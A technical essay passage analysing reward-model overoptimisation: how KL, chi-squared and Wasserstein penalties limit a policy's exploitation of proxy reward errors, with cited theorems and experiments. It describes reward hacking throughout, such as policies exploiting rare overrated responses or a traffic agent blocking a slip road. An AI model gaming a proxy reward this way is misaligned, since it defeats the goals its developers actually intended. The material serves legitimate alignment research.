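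Convex duality gives a shorter explanation of the theorem. For a heavy-tailed error, exp(t/β) · P_π₀(e > t) goes to infinity for every β, so the exponential moment and Φ_β(e) are both infinite. The bound for a hard limit K was the smallest value of βK + Φ_β(e) over all β, so it is infinite too. If the worst-case error within the limit were finite, duality would make it equal to this infinite bound, a contradiction. The worst case is therefore infinite for every K above zero. Unlike with exponential tails, raising β doesn't restore the guarantee.

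The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together with a fixed β, and true reward might grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once the average proxy reward is large, a policy under a cap may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

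A model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many texts, so its errors have a maximum and their distribution can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. In that case Φ(e) is finite, but a few extreme responses may make it too large to be useful. Capping the proxy reward removes extreme scores, but it introduces another error if the true reward can also be extreme, as with profits from trading shares.

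Changing the optimisation method doesn't necessarily help either. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true reward returns to its original level as the threshold rises. Nearly every response that passes a very high threshold does so because of its error.

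### Independent and dependent errors

A KL penalty gives a much better result when the error e is light-tailed and independent of the true reward r under the reference policy. The best penalised policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/β), which equals exp(r/β) · exp(e/β). Because of independence, the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. The policy therefore earns the same average true reward as one trained directly on r with the same β, although it moves further from the reference. As β falls towards zero, average true reward rises without limit if r has no upper limit.

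Kwa and colleagues state this result for light-tailed errors and rewards in general, but it requires a slightly stronger assumption. With exponential tails, the penalised objective becomes infinite when β is below some value, and no best policy exists.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that a seemingly mild weakening of it is not enough. In their example, true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except when true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has mean zero and variance 4. The reward model is right on average at every level of true reward, but as selection becomes stricter, the top scores come almost entirely from responses in this middle range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of average true reward at 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because responses near the top of the range need the smallest errors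 to reach a given score. In either case, true reward stops improving.

True reward can also fall. Suppose the noisy responses are instead those with true reward between −2 and −1. The table compares the average true reward of the best penalised policy with that of one trained on a perfect reward model.

| β | Perfect reward model | Noise on poor responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
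| 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.60 |
| 0.33 | 3.00 | −1.21 |

This is overoptimisation with light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of true reward. The square-root bound doesn't assume independence, so it still holds with s = 2. It limits how fast the average error can grow, but once β is small enough, the average error still grows faster than the proxy reward does.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

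Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify because of an outlier.

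Sampling rarely finds extreme responses, so the team also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about exp(−1,340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of average reward for a KL divergence of 13.35, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large reward for a small divergence.

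These tests measured the proxy reward, but the exponential-moment condition concerns the error. A light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error, unless extreme errors and extreme true rewards cancel. A sample of 16,000 texts also can't rule out large errors with a probability of one in a billion, and errors that rare were enough in the power-law example. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

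More recent evidence suggests the answer depends on how hard anyone tries to exploit the reward model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so for one set of experiments they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially. In another, they attacked the reward model through its input tokens, and its own weaknesses produced heavy-tailed scores. The tails grew heavier as training exploited the reward model under a KL penalty.

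Zhang and colleagues also tested penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is log(E_π₀[L^α]) / (α − 1). At order 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. Because it raises the density ratio L to the power α, it penalizes making very rare responses common more heavily than KL does. In both sets of experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the growth of the tails and kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL did.

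Zhang and colleagues' theory covers rewards whose probability of exceeding t falls like exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1. These tails are much lighter than a power law's, but limiting KL still doesn't bound the average reward. For example, a policy could draw n responses and return the highest-reward one with probability c/log n, and a random one otherwise. Its KL divergence from the reference stays bounded as n grows, but when θ is 0.5 its average reward grows at least in proportion to log n. Limiting the Rényi divergence does bound the average reward, although their bound doesn't shrink to zero when the policy stays at the reference.

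### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), are older than most of this theory. Gao and colleagues used language models from the GPT-3 series. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the comparisons, and kept the rest for testing.

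They optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty towards the starting policy, and using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They computed the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which Mroueh later proved to be an upper bound under fairly general conditions.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

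best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose that formula using runs with n up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10). Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so gold reward peaked at a higher value and a larger d. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

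The sub-Gaussian bound on the largest possible gain in reward grows in proportion to the square root of KL. Proxy scores eventually grew roughly in that proportion too, though a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly. The curves match the prediction less well at both ends. Near the starting policy, the reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope in d, which no sub-Gaussian reward allows, and Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails there.

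In the best-of-n formula, gold reward far from the starting policy falls in proportion to d², which is the KL divergence. If the proxy reward keeps rising, the average error must grow at least that fast. A sub-Gaussian error can grow only in proportion to d, so either gold reward eventually falls more slowly than the formula predicts or the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. We can't tell which from the curves without an estimate of s.

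Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in gold reward to independent noise. If true reward and noise are both normal, selecting for a high sum raises each in proportion to its variance, so gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They attribute the fall in gold reward that they observed mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, because their own measurements suggested light tails. But they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

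In the runs with a KL penalty, the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. Gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the penalty. The square-root bound also depends only on the divergence reached. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings.

### What later work has changed

Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, and measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's outputs. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data don't favour the formula's logarithm over a parabola.

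Mroueh connects the fall in gold reward to the exponential moment. Let π\* be the optimal policy under the true reward with the same β. The optimal policy under the proxy then has an average error of at least β · log E_π\*[exp(e/β)]. Some damage is therefore unavoidable if the reward model overrates the responses π\* would give, whereas the central inequality used the exponential moment under the reference policy to limit the damage.

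The square root itself turns out to be exact only in special cases. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the best penalised policy gains exactly

β · (KL(π, π₀) + KL(π₀, π))

in proxy reward. For a Gaussian reward this equals its standard deviation times √(2 · KL). In the three-response example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.073 and 0.059, and proxy reward rises by 0.132. The gain can also be estimated from the reference policy's responses alone, typically with fewer than a thousand per prompt. Small values of β need more, because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the exponential average.

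Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with actual methods on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL divergence, while three common training methods fell well short. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some of a trained policy's KL divergence therefore comes from changes that don't increase reward, so the square-root bound may greatly overstate the policy's error.

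Errors that are independent of the true reward cause no loss at a given β, however large they are. The same paper describes the harm from an imperfect proxy as growing exponentially with the error divided by β, but its formula divides exp(e/β) by its average under the ideal policy, and the two cancel when the errors are independent of the true reward. The exponential factor is dangerous when large errors occur on responses with low true reward.

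Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ, and a policy can learn about them only through M comparisons. Its gain in true reward is then at most

σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), moving further can't raise this ceiling, because the policy has run out of information about which responses are better.

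The experiments on the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments therefore support very slow growth in peak gold reward with more data, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

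## Which reward errors does a chi-squared penalty tolerate?

Under a chi-squared penalty, the effect of a reward error depends on its mean and variance over the reference policy's responses. The penalty tolerates a reward model that enormously overrates a few responses if they are rare enough to keep the variance small.

### The variance condition

Let m be the mean of the error under the reference policy, s² its variance, and χ²(π, π₀) the chi-squared divergence. Density ratios average to 1, so for any policy

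E_π[e] − β · χ²(π, π₀) = m + E_π₀[(L − 1)(e − m) − β(L − 1)²]

For each response, the expression inside the average is a parabola in L − 1. It peaks at L − 1 = (e − m)/(2β), where it equals (e − m)²/(4β). The ratios that reach these peaks average to 1, as probabilities must, so

Φ(e) = m + s²/(4β)

This formula is exact as long as none of those ratios is negative, meaning no response has an error more than 2β below the mean. Overratings can be arbitrarily large. If a response's error is below that threshold, the policy that exploits the error most gives the response zero probability, and the formula becomes a conservative upper bound on Φ(e).

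In the three-response example with C overrated by one point and β = 1, m is 0.1 and s² is 0.09. Φ(e) is 0.123 under the chi-squared penalty and 0.159 under KL. Halving β to match KL's curvature raises the chi-squared value to 0.145.

Φ(e) stays within a budget b if the mean error m and variance s² satisfy s² ≤ 4β(b − m). With β = 0.5, a budget of 1 and a mean error of zero, the variance can be as high as 2. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by 100 points and underrates the rest by 0.01. The variance is about 1, so Φ(e) is 0.5 under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 95.4 under a KL penalty with the same β.

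The power-law error from the discussion of catastrophic Goodhart has a variance of 0.75, so its conjugate at β = 1 is 1.69. The exploit that produced errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred has a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Moving the exploit to errors above 1,000,000 raises the chi-squared divergence to about 100 million and lowers the KL divergence almost to zero.

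A chi-squared penalty gives no guarantee at any value of β when the reward error has a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite. This happens when the probability of an error above t falls like 1/t² or more slowly.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz bound

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares. Applied to (L − 1)(e − m), it gives

E_π[e] − m ≤ s · √χ²(π, π₀)

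Minimizing β · χ² + s²/(4β) over β gives the same bound. A policy reaches this bound when L − 1 is proportional to e − m.

Close to the reference policy, chi-squared is about twice the KL divergence, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound s · √χ² nearly equals the sub-Gaussian bound s · √(2 · KL). Farther away, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows much faster. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9 and a chi-squared divergence of about 499. The average error can then exceed its reference mean by at most 3.4s if the error is sub-Gaussian, but by as much as 22s if we know only the variance. Because χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is at least 148s at a KL divergence of 10. Knowing only the variance is therefore useful near the reference policy, but it gives almost no useful limit at the distances that many experiments on overoptimisation reach.

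The square root suggests a different penalty, λ · √χ²(π, π₀). Suppose the developers trust that the error's standard deviation under the reference is at most λ, but know nothing else about its shape. For a given policy, the most harmful such error is proportional to L − 1 and causes a loss of exactly λ · √χ². Maximising proxy reward minus λ · √χ² therefore gives the best worst-case result over all errors within that limit.

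The limit is a sharp threshold in the conjugate Φ(e). When s ≤ λ, no policy can gain enough from the error to outweigh the square-root penalty, so Φ(e) equals m. When s > λ, even a small shift towards overrated responses gains s · √χ² and is penalized by only λ · √χ², so Φ(e) rises above m. The ordinary chi-squared penalty has no such threshold because it is quadratic in the size of the shift, so any variance in the error raises Φ(e) above m.

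For a single prompt, the square-root penalty also makes the best policy change abruptly with λ. If λ is above the standard deviation of the proxy reward, the best policy is the reference policy. If λ is even slightly below it, the best policy gives zero probability to at least the lowest-scoring response.

### From exponential to truncated linear weighting

Putting the proxy reward in place of the error gives the best policy under the ordinary penalty. Its density ratio is

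L(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − τ)/(2β))

with the cutoff τ chosen so that the ratios average to 1. Responses that score below τ disappear. Above it, the density ratio grows in a straight line: each extra point of proxy reward adds 1/(2β), whereas under KL each extra point multiplies the ratio by exp(1/β).

The KL and chi-squared policies differ most on rare responses. On the prompt where C scores one point above A and B, with β = 0.1, a reference probability of 10% for C rises to above 99.9% under the KL policy and to 55% under the chi-squared policy. If C's reference probability is 0.01%, the KL policy still gives C 69% of the time, while the chi-squared policy gives it 0.06% of the time. Halving β for chi-squared raises this only to 0.11%. An extreme reward error looks like a very high score on a very rare response, and the linear rule keeps such responses rare even when the score is deserved.

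No density ratio under the linear rule exceeds 1 + (highest proxy reward − average proxy reward)/(2β). Because of this bound, one can sample from the policy without training anything. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) estimates the cutoff from the scores of a batch of reference responses, then draws more responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its density ratio. The number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to the reward range divided by β.

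### What preference data can control

A condition on the variance is useful because ordinary preference data can meet it. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) study a reward model trained on n comparisons between responses from the reference policy. They assume that rewards are bounded, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the family of reward models includes the true reward. Standard statistical theory then gives an upper bound, proportional to 1/n, on the average squared error in reward differences between pairs of reference responses.

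For a single prompt, that average is exactly 2s², because a constant error cancels in the differences. The same data control the exponential moment much less well, because a response too rare to appear among the comparisons adds little to the variance, but exp(e/β) can greatly magnify its error when β is small.

Huang and colleagues use this to compare the trained policy with any other policy π\*, called the comparator. For a policy that exactly maximises proxy reward minus β · χ², their argument gives

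E_π\*[r] − E_π[r] ≤ s · √χ²(π\*, π₀) + β · χ²(π\*, π₀) + s²/(4β)

The square-root term allows for the reward model underrating the comparator, and β · χ²(π\*, π₀) is the penalty for moving to the comparator. The remaining term, s²/(4β), is the most that the trained policy can gain from reward errors after subtracting its own penalty. The trained policy's divergence does not appear on the right-hand side because the penalty offsets the error it could cause. Choosing β = s/(2√χ²(π\*, π₀)) makes the right-hand side 2s · √χ²(π\*, π₀).

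The literature usually states such results using a coverage coefficient, C(π) = E_π[L], which equals 1 + χ²(π, π₀). For a policy that always gives one response, C(π) is 1 divided by that response's reference probability. The guarantee depends only on the comparator's coverage, so the trained policy does nearly as well as every policy the data cover well. Methods without this property need data that cover every policy training might produce. But the ideal β depends on which comparator the developers have in mind, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

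### Why KL is too weak for this guarantee

Huang and colleagues show the weakness of KL with a prompt that has four possible responses. With 1,000 comparisons, the example works out as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

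There is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The mistaken proxy then fits the comparisons as well as the true reward does. No algorithm can find the good rare response in that case, but a sensible one should still learn to give the safe response, whose coverage coefficient is only 2. The next table shows the true reward of the policy that maximises the mistaken proxy minus the penalty. The reference policy earns 0.25.

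| β | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.458 |
| 0.10 | 0.433 | 0.499 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.498 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.493 |

Once β falls below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 here, the KL policy gives the rare bad response more often than the safe one. The chi-squared policy at β = 0.01 still gives the bad response only 1.4% of the time. The error's standard deviation is 0.032, so the guarantee with the ideal β allows a loss of 0.063 relative to always giving the safe response. The actual loss at the ideal β is about 0.004.

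A KL penalty with β near 0.15 would do well on this prompt, so the full proof adds another prompt, on which the safe response is better than the rest by only 0.05. With β above 0.072, the KL policy picks the safe response there at most two thirds of the time. No single β works for both prompts, and the loss under KL shrinks no faster than 1/log n as the amount of data n grows, while under chi-squared it shrinks like 1/√n. Adding an imitation term to the KL objective, as several groups have proposed, fails on the same example.

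The contrast is a worst case. It relies on the algorithm choosing the wrong one of two tied reward models, and on responses that each have a probability of about one over the number of comparisons. Language models have vast numbers of responses that rare, but the construction can't show whether a real reward model would score them this badly, because that depends on how the reward model generalises.

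### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues turn the idea into a training method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), by changing one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies r̂ = β · log L plus a constant, so DPO treats β · log L as the reward and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. χPO replaces β · log L with β · (L + log L).

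The logarithm comes from an added KL term. A pure chi-squared penalty gives zero probability to every response below the cutoff, so the rewards of those responses can't be recovered from the policy. The KL term keeps every probability above zero. The full penalty is half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. The guarantee has the same form for any KL weight above zero and up to 1. The density ratio still grows roughly linearly with reward for high-scoring responses, and it falls exponentially as reward decreases for low-scoring ones.

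The method assumes that raters' preferences reflect consistent scores. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

The experiment tested χPO on summarisation, using a one-billion-parameter language model and about 93,000 comparisons. For each of 512 prompts, GPT-4o judged whether the model's summary beat the one in the dataset. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

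| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, one pass with β = 0.05, DPO and χPO perform equally well within the margin of error. With a small β or long training, χPO's performance degrades far less than DPO's.

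The experiment is weaker evidence for chi-squared in particular. The density ratios made training unstable, so the team tried several variants of χPO for each β. According to the appendix, five of the six results used a milder penalty that grows like L^1.25 instead of L². At the same β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO did, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. DPO with a larger β would have been a useful comparison. Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite the method as evidence that penalties beyond KL deserve a systematic theory.

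### Correlated proxies

Reward errors also arise when designers write the proxy by hand, and then there may be no training data to limit the variance. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a weaker assumption. They call a proxy ρ-correlated if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy, which serves as the reference policy, visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

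In their traffic simulation, for example, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. A policy trained on the proxy learns to park a car on the slip road, which lets motorway traffic flow freely but traps the drivers behind the parked car.

Their theorem follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call the results ẑ for the proxy and z for the true reward. Then

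ẑ = ρ · z + u

where u has mean 0, is uncorrelated with z, and has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, no policy can raise the average of u above √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Subtracting this from the average of ẑ and dividing by ρ gives

E_π[z] ≥ (1/ρ) · (E_π[ẑ] − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(π, π₀)))

On the original scale, this means maximising proxy reward minus λ · √χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). For correlations of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, λ is 0.87, 0.44 and 0.14 standard deviations. The split is less strict than a limit on e, because a proxy that only scales up the true reward has a correlation of 1 and needs no penalty. A learned reward model also fits the definition, since its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε if its mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance.

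If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has improved on the base policy. Developers can estimate every term in it except ρ. But the guaranteed gain is small when the correlation is weak. At ρ = 0.5, it is at most 0.27 · √χ² standard deviations. For every correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where the guaranteed gain can never be positive, even though better policies exist.

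Their example with ρ = 0.5 has two kinds of situation, and the policy has a real choice only in the kind that makes up two thirds of cases. There the proxy ranks the two actions correctly, and always taking the better one raises true reward by 0.82 standard deviations. The theorem guarantees only that true reward falls by no more than 0.60 standard deviations. The proxy is wrong only about differences between situations, which the policy can't exploit. The same would happen with a reward model that misjudged which prompts are hard but ranked the responses to each prompt well. Measuring the correlation within prompts would avoid the problem.

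*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps this definition but trains directly against the worst true reward that has the given correlation.

### Occupancy measures and action distributions

For policies that act over many steps, the theorem requires the divergence between occupancy measures, which count visits to states as well as actions. The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in the states that the trained policy reaches. The two divergences are the same for a chatbot that gives one response to a prompt, but they differ when small changes in behaviour accumulate.

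Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action distributions can replace the occupancy penalty, whatever f-divergence or scaling it uses. In their counterexample, an agent starts in a good state and can fall permanently into a bad one. The discount factor is 0.99, and the probability of falling at each step is 1% under the base policy and 2% under the new one. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions in the good state is only 0.004, but the good state's share of discounted time drops from a half to a third. If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, the new policy can gain more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty.

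An occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) estimates the density ratio by training a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The network's output approximates the logarithm of this ratio. At every step, ORPO subtracts a penalty based on the ratio from the proxy reward.

The experiments covered four multi-step tasks and one chatbot task. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic, and the proxy puts more weight on the price of insulin than on health. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. For the chatbot, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a small one supplied the proxy. The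 table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength for each method, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
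| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 | – |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 | – |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The gridworld figures for KL occupancy penalties come from the full results, which include settings that scored better than the 7.07 and 6.86 in the paper's summary.

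Occupancy penalties had the clearest advantage in the glucose task. Action penalties did no better than the base policy, because giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising states and actions together recovered most of the improvement that training on the true reward gave. In the pandemic task, occupancy penalties also helped where action penalties didn't, though every method fell far short of training on the true reward.

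The evidence for chi-squared over KL is less consistent. Chi-squared did better in all four multi-step tasks when the penalty covered states and actions together, but by a wide margin only in the gridworld. When the penalty covered states alone, KL did better in the traffic and pandemic tasks, although its traffic results varied greatly between runs. When the penalty covered actions alone, the two were nearly equal. For these tasks, the choice of which distributions to compare seems to matter more than the choice between the two divergences.

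For the chatbot, the median win rates against the base policy differed little, at 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The worst of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%. Chi-squared was also easier to tune, since it beat the base policy at every tested strength from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. The chi-squared runs used the ordinary penalty, without the square root in the theorem. In every task, the researchers picked the best strength by looking at the true reward, which developers can't do.

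### Responses that the reference policy never produces

Variance and correlation under the reference policy are averages over its own responses, so an error of any size on a response it never gives leaves them unchanged. Reward models are least reliable on those responses. Laidlaw and colleagues regard this tolerance as an advantage of their definition, because realistic proxies can be wildly wrong in unusual states.

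The chi-squared penalty limits the effect of reward errors on responses that the reference policy rarely or never gives. Any policy that gives a response with zero reference probability has an infinite chi-squared divergence. For responses with tiny but nonzero reference probability, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound applies. If a group of responses has total reference probability p and their errors are within M of the mean error, together they can add at most M · √(p · χ²) to the average error. With M = 10, p = one in 100 million and a chi-squared divergence of 100, that is 0.01 points.

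The variance is hard to measure because a sample can miss rare, large errors. An error of 1,000 points on one response in a million adds 1 to the variance, but a sample of 100,000 reference responses has a 90% chance of missing it. A measured variance is therefore reliable only if there is also a limit on how large any error can be. Huang and colleagues assume such a limit by bounding the rewards.

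Estimating the penalty raises a similar problem. ORPO's second network has little training data from states that the base policy rarely visits, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to clip its contribution because training otherwise failed with numerical errors. Huang and colleagues also cap the density ratio in a version of their method that uses ordinary reinforcement learning, but they account for the cap in their proof. The theorem behind ORPO requires an infinite penalty for visiting a state that the base policy never reaches. Clipping makes that penalty finite, so a large enough proxy error there could still be worth exploiting.

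The penalty also keeps the policy away from good responses that the reference rarely gives. If the best response has a reference probability of one in 10,000, its coverage coefficient is 10,000, and the loss relative to always giving it is only guaranteed to be below about 200s. To bring that bound below one point, s, the error's standard deviation, would have to be under 0.005. There will seldom be enough comparisons from the reference policy to achieve that. Collecting new comparisons from the partly trained policy, and using that policy as the new reference, makes the response more likely to appear in the data.

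## Which reward errors does a Wasserstein penalty tolerate?

Under a Wasserstein penalty, the effect of a reward error depends on how steeply the error rises from one response to another. The penalty tolerates very large errors on rare responses if they grow gradually with distance, but it offers little protection when a tiny edit sharply raises the score.

### The slope condition

Write d(y, y′) for the distance between two responses. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two responses differ by at most the distance between them. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* relies on the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which turns the Wasserstein-1 distance into a maximum over such functions:

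W(π, π₀) = the largest value of E_π[g] − E_π₀[g] over all 1-Lipschitz functions g

Moving probability from y′ to y raises the average of g by at most d(y, y′) per unit moved. Changing π₀ into π therefore raises the average of any g by at most the smallest total distance, weighted by the probability moved, needed to make the change. By the theorem, some g reaches this bound.

Now suppose that the reward error never changes by more than λ per unit of distance. Then e/λ is 1-Lipschitz, and with m for the mean error under the reference policy,

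E_π[e] − m ≤ λ · W(π, π₀)

The right-hand side is the penalty itself, so no policy can achieve a net gain from the error, and Φ(e) = m. If the error rises faster than λ per unit of distance from some response the reference policy gives, shifting a little probability up that slope raises the expected error by more than it raises the penalty, and Φ(e) exceeds m. The square-root chi-squared penalty has a similar threshold, but it applies to the error's standard deviation, which has to stay below λ.

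In the example with A, B and C on a line, one policy moves 0.3 of the probability from A to C. For that policy, the most harmful error within the slope limit overrates B by λ and C by 2λ, relative to A. With this error, the move raises the average error by 0.6λ, which equals the penalty.

For any error within the limit, the inequality that compares the trained policy with the reference has no error term left:

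E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − E_π₀[r̂] − λ · W(π, π₀)

Any policy that beats the reference on the penalised objective has therefore improved the true reward. But if the proxy reward never rises by more than λ per unit of distance, no policy can beat the reference on that objective. A useful λ has to lie above the steepest slope of the error and below the steepest slope of the proxy, so one exists only if the error's steepest slope is smaller than the proxy's.

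### Errors that are too steep

For steeper errors, the conjugate is

Φ(e) = E_y′∼π₀[the largest value of e(y) − λ · d(y, y′) over all responses y]

Each bit of reference probability starts at some response y′ and can move to any response. Any set of destinations gives a valid policy, so each bit can go to its own best destination independently. The formula therefore has no counterpart to η, which kept the density ratios averaging to 1 in the f-divergence case. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves the formula for continuous losses and distances.

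This example uses the reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, with a reward model that overrates C by one point and scores A and B correctly. The error rises by 1 from B to C, which are one unit apart, and by 0.5 per unit of distance from A to C. For each starting point, the table gives the largest value of the error minus λ times the distance from that point.

| λ | Starting at A | Starting at B | Starting at C | Φ(e) |
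|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 |

At λ = 1, moving any probability isn't worth the penalty, and Φ(e) is the mean error. At 0.6, the policy that exploits the error most moves all of B's probability to C and leaves A's unchanged. At 0.25, it moves all the probability to C.

Even a steep jump in the error does limited harm if the jump is small. If the error stays within the slope limit except for jumps of at most M, then e(y) − λ · d(y, y′) is at most e(y′) + M, so Φ(e) is at most m + M.

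This conjugate is harder to estimate than the one for KL, which needs only the errors on a sample of reference responses. The Wasserstein conjugate requires searching around each sampled response for the worst neighbour. Sinha and colleagues use squared distance, which makes the search easy if the loss is smooth and the penalty strong. They also prove that the search is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, because the loss then has kinks.

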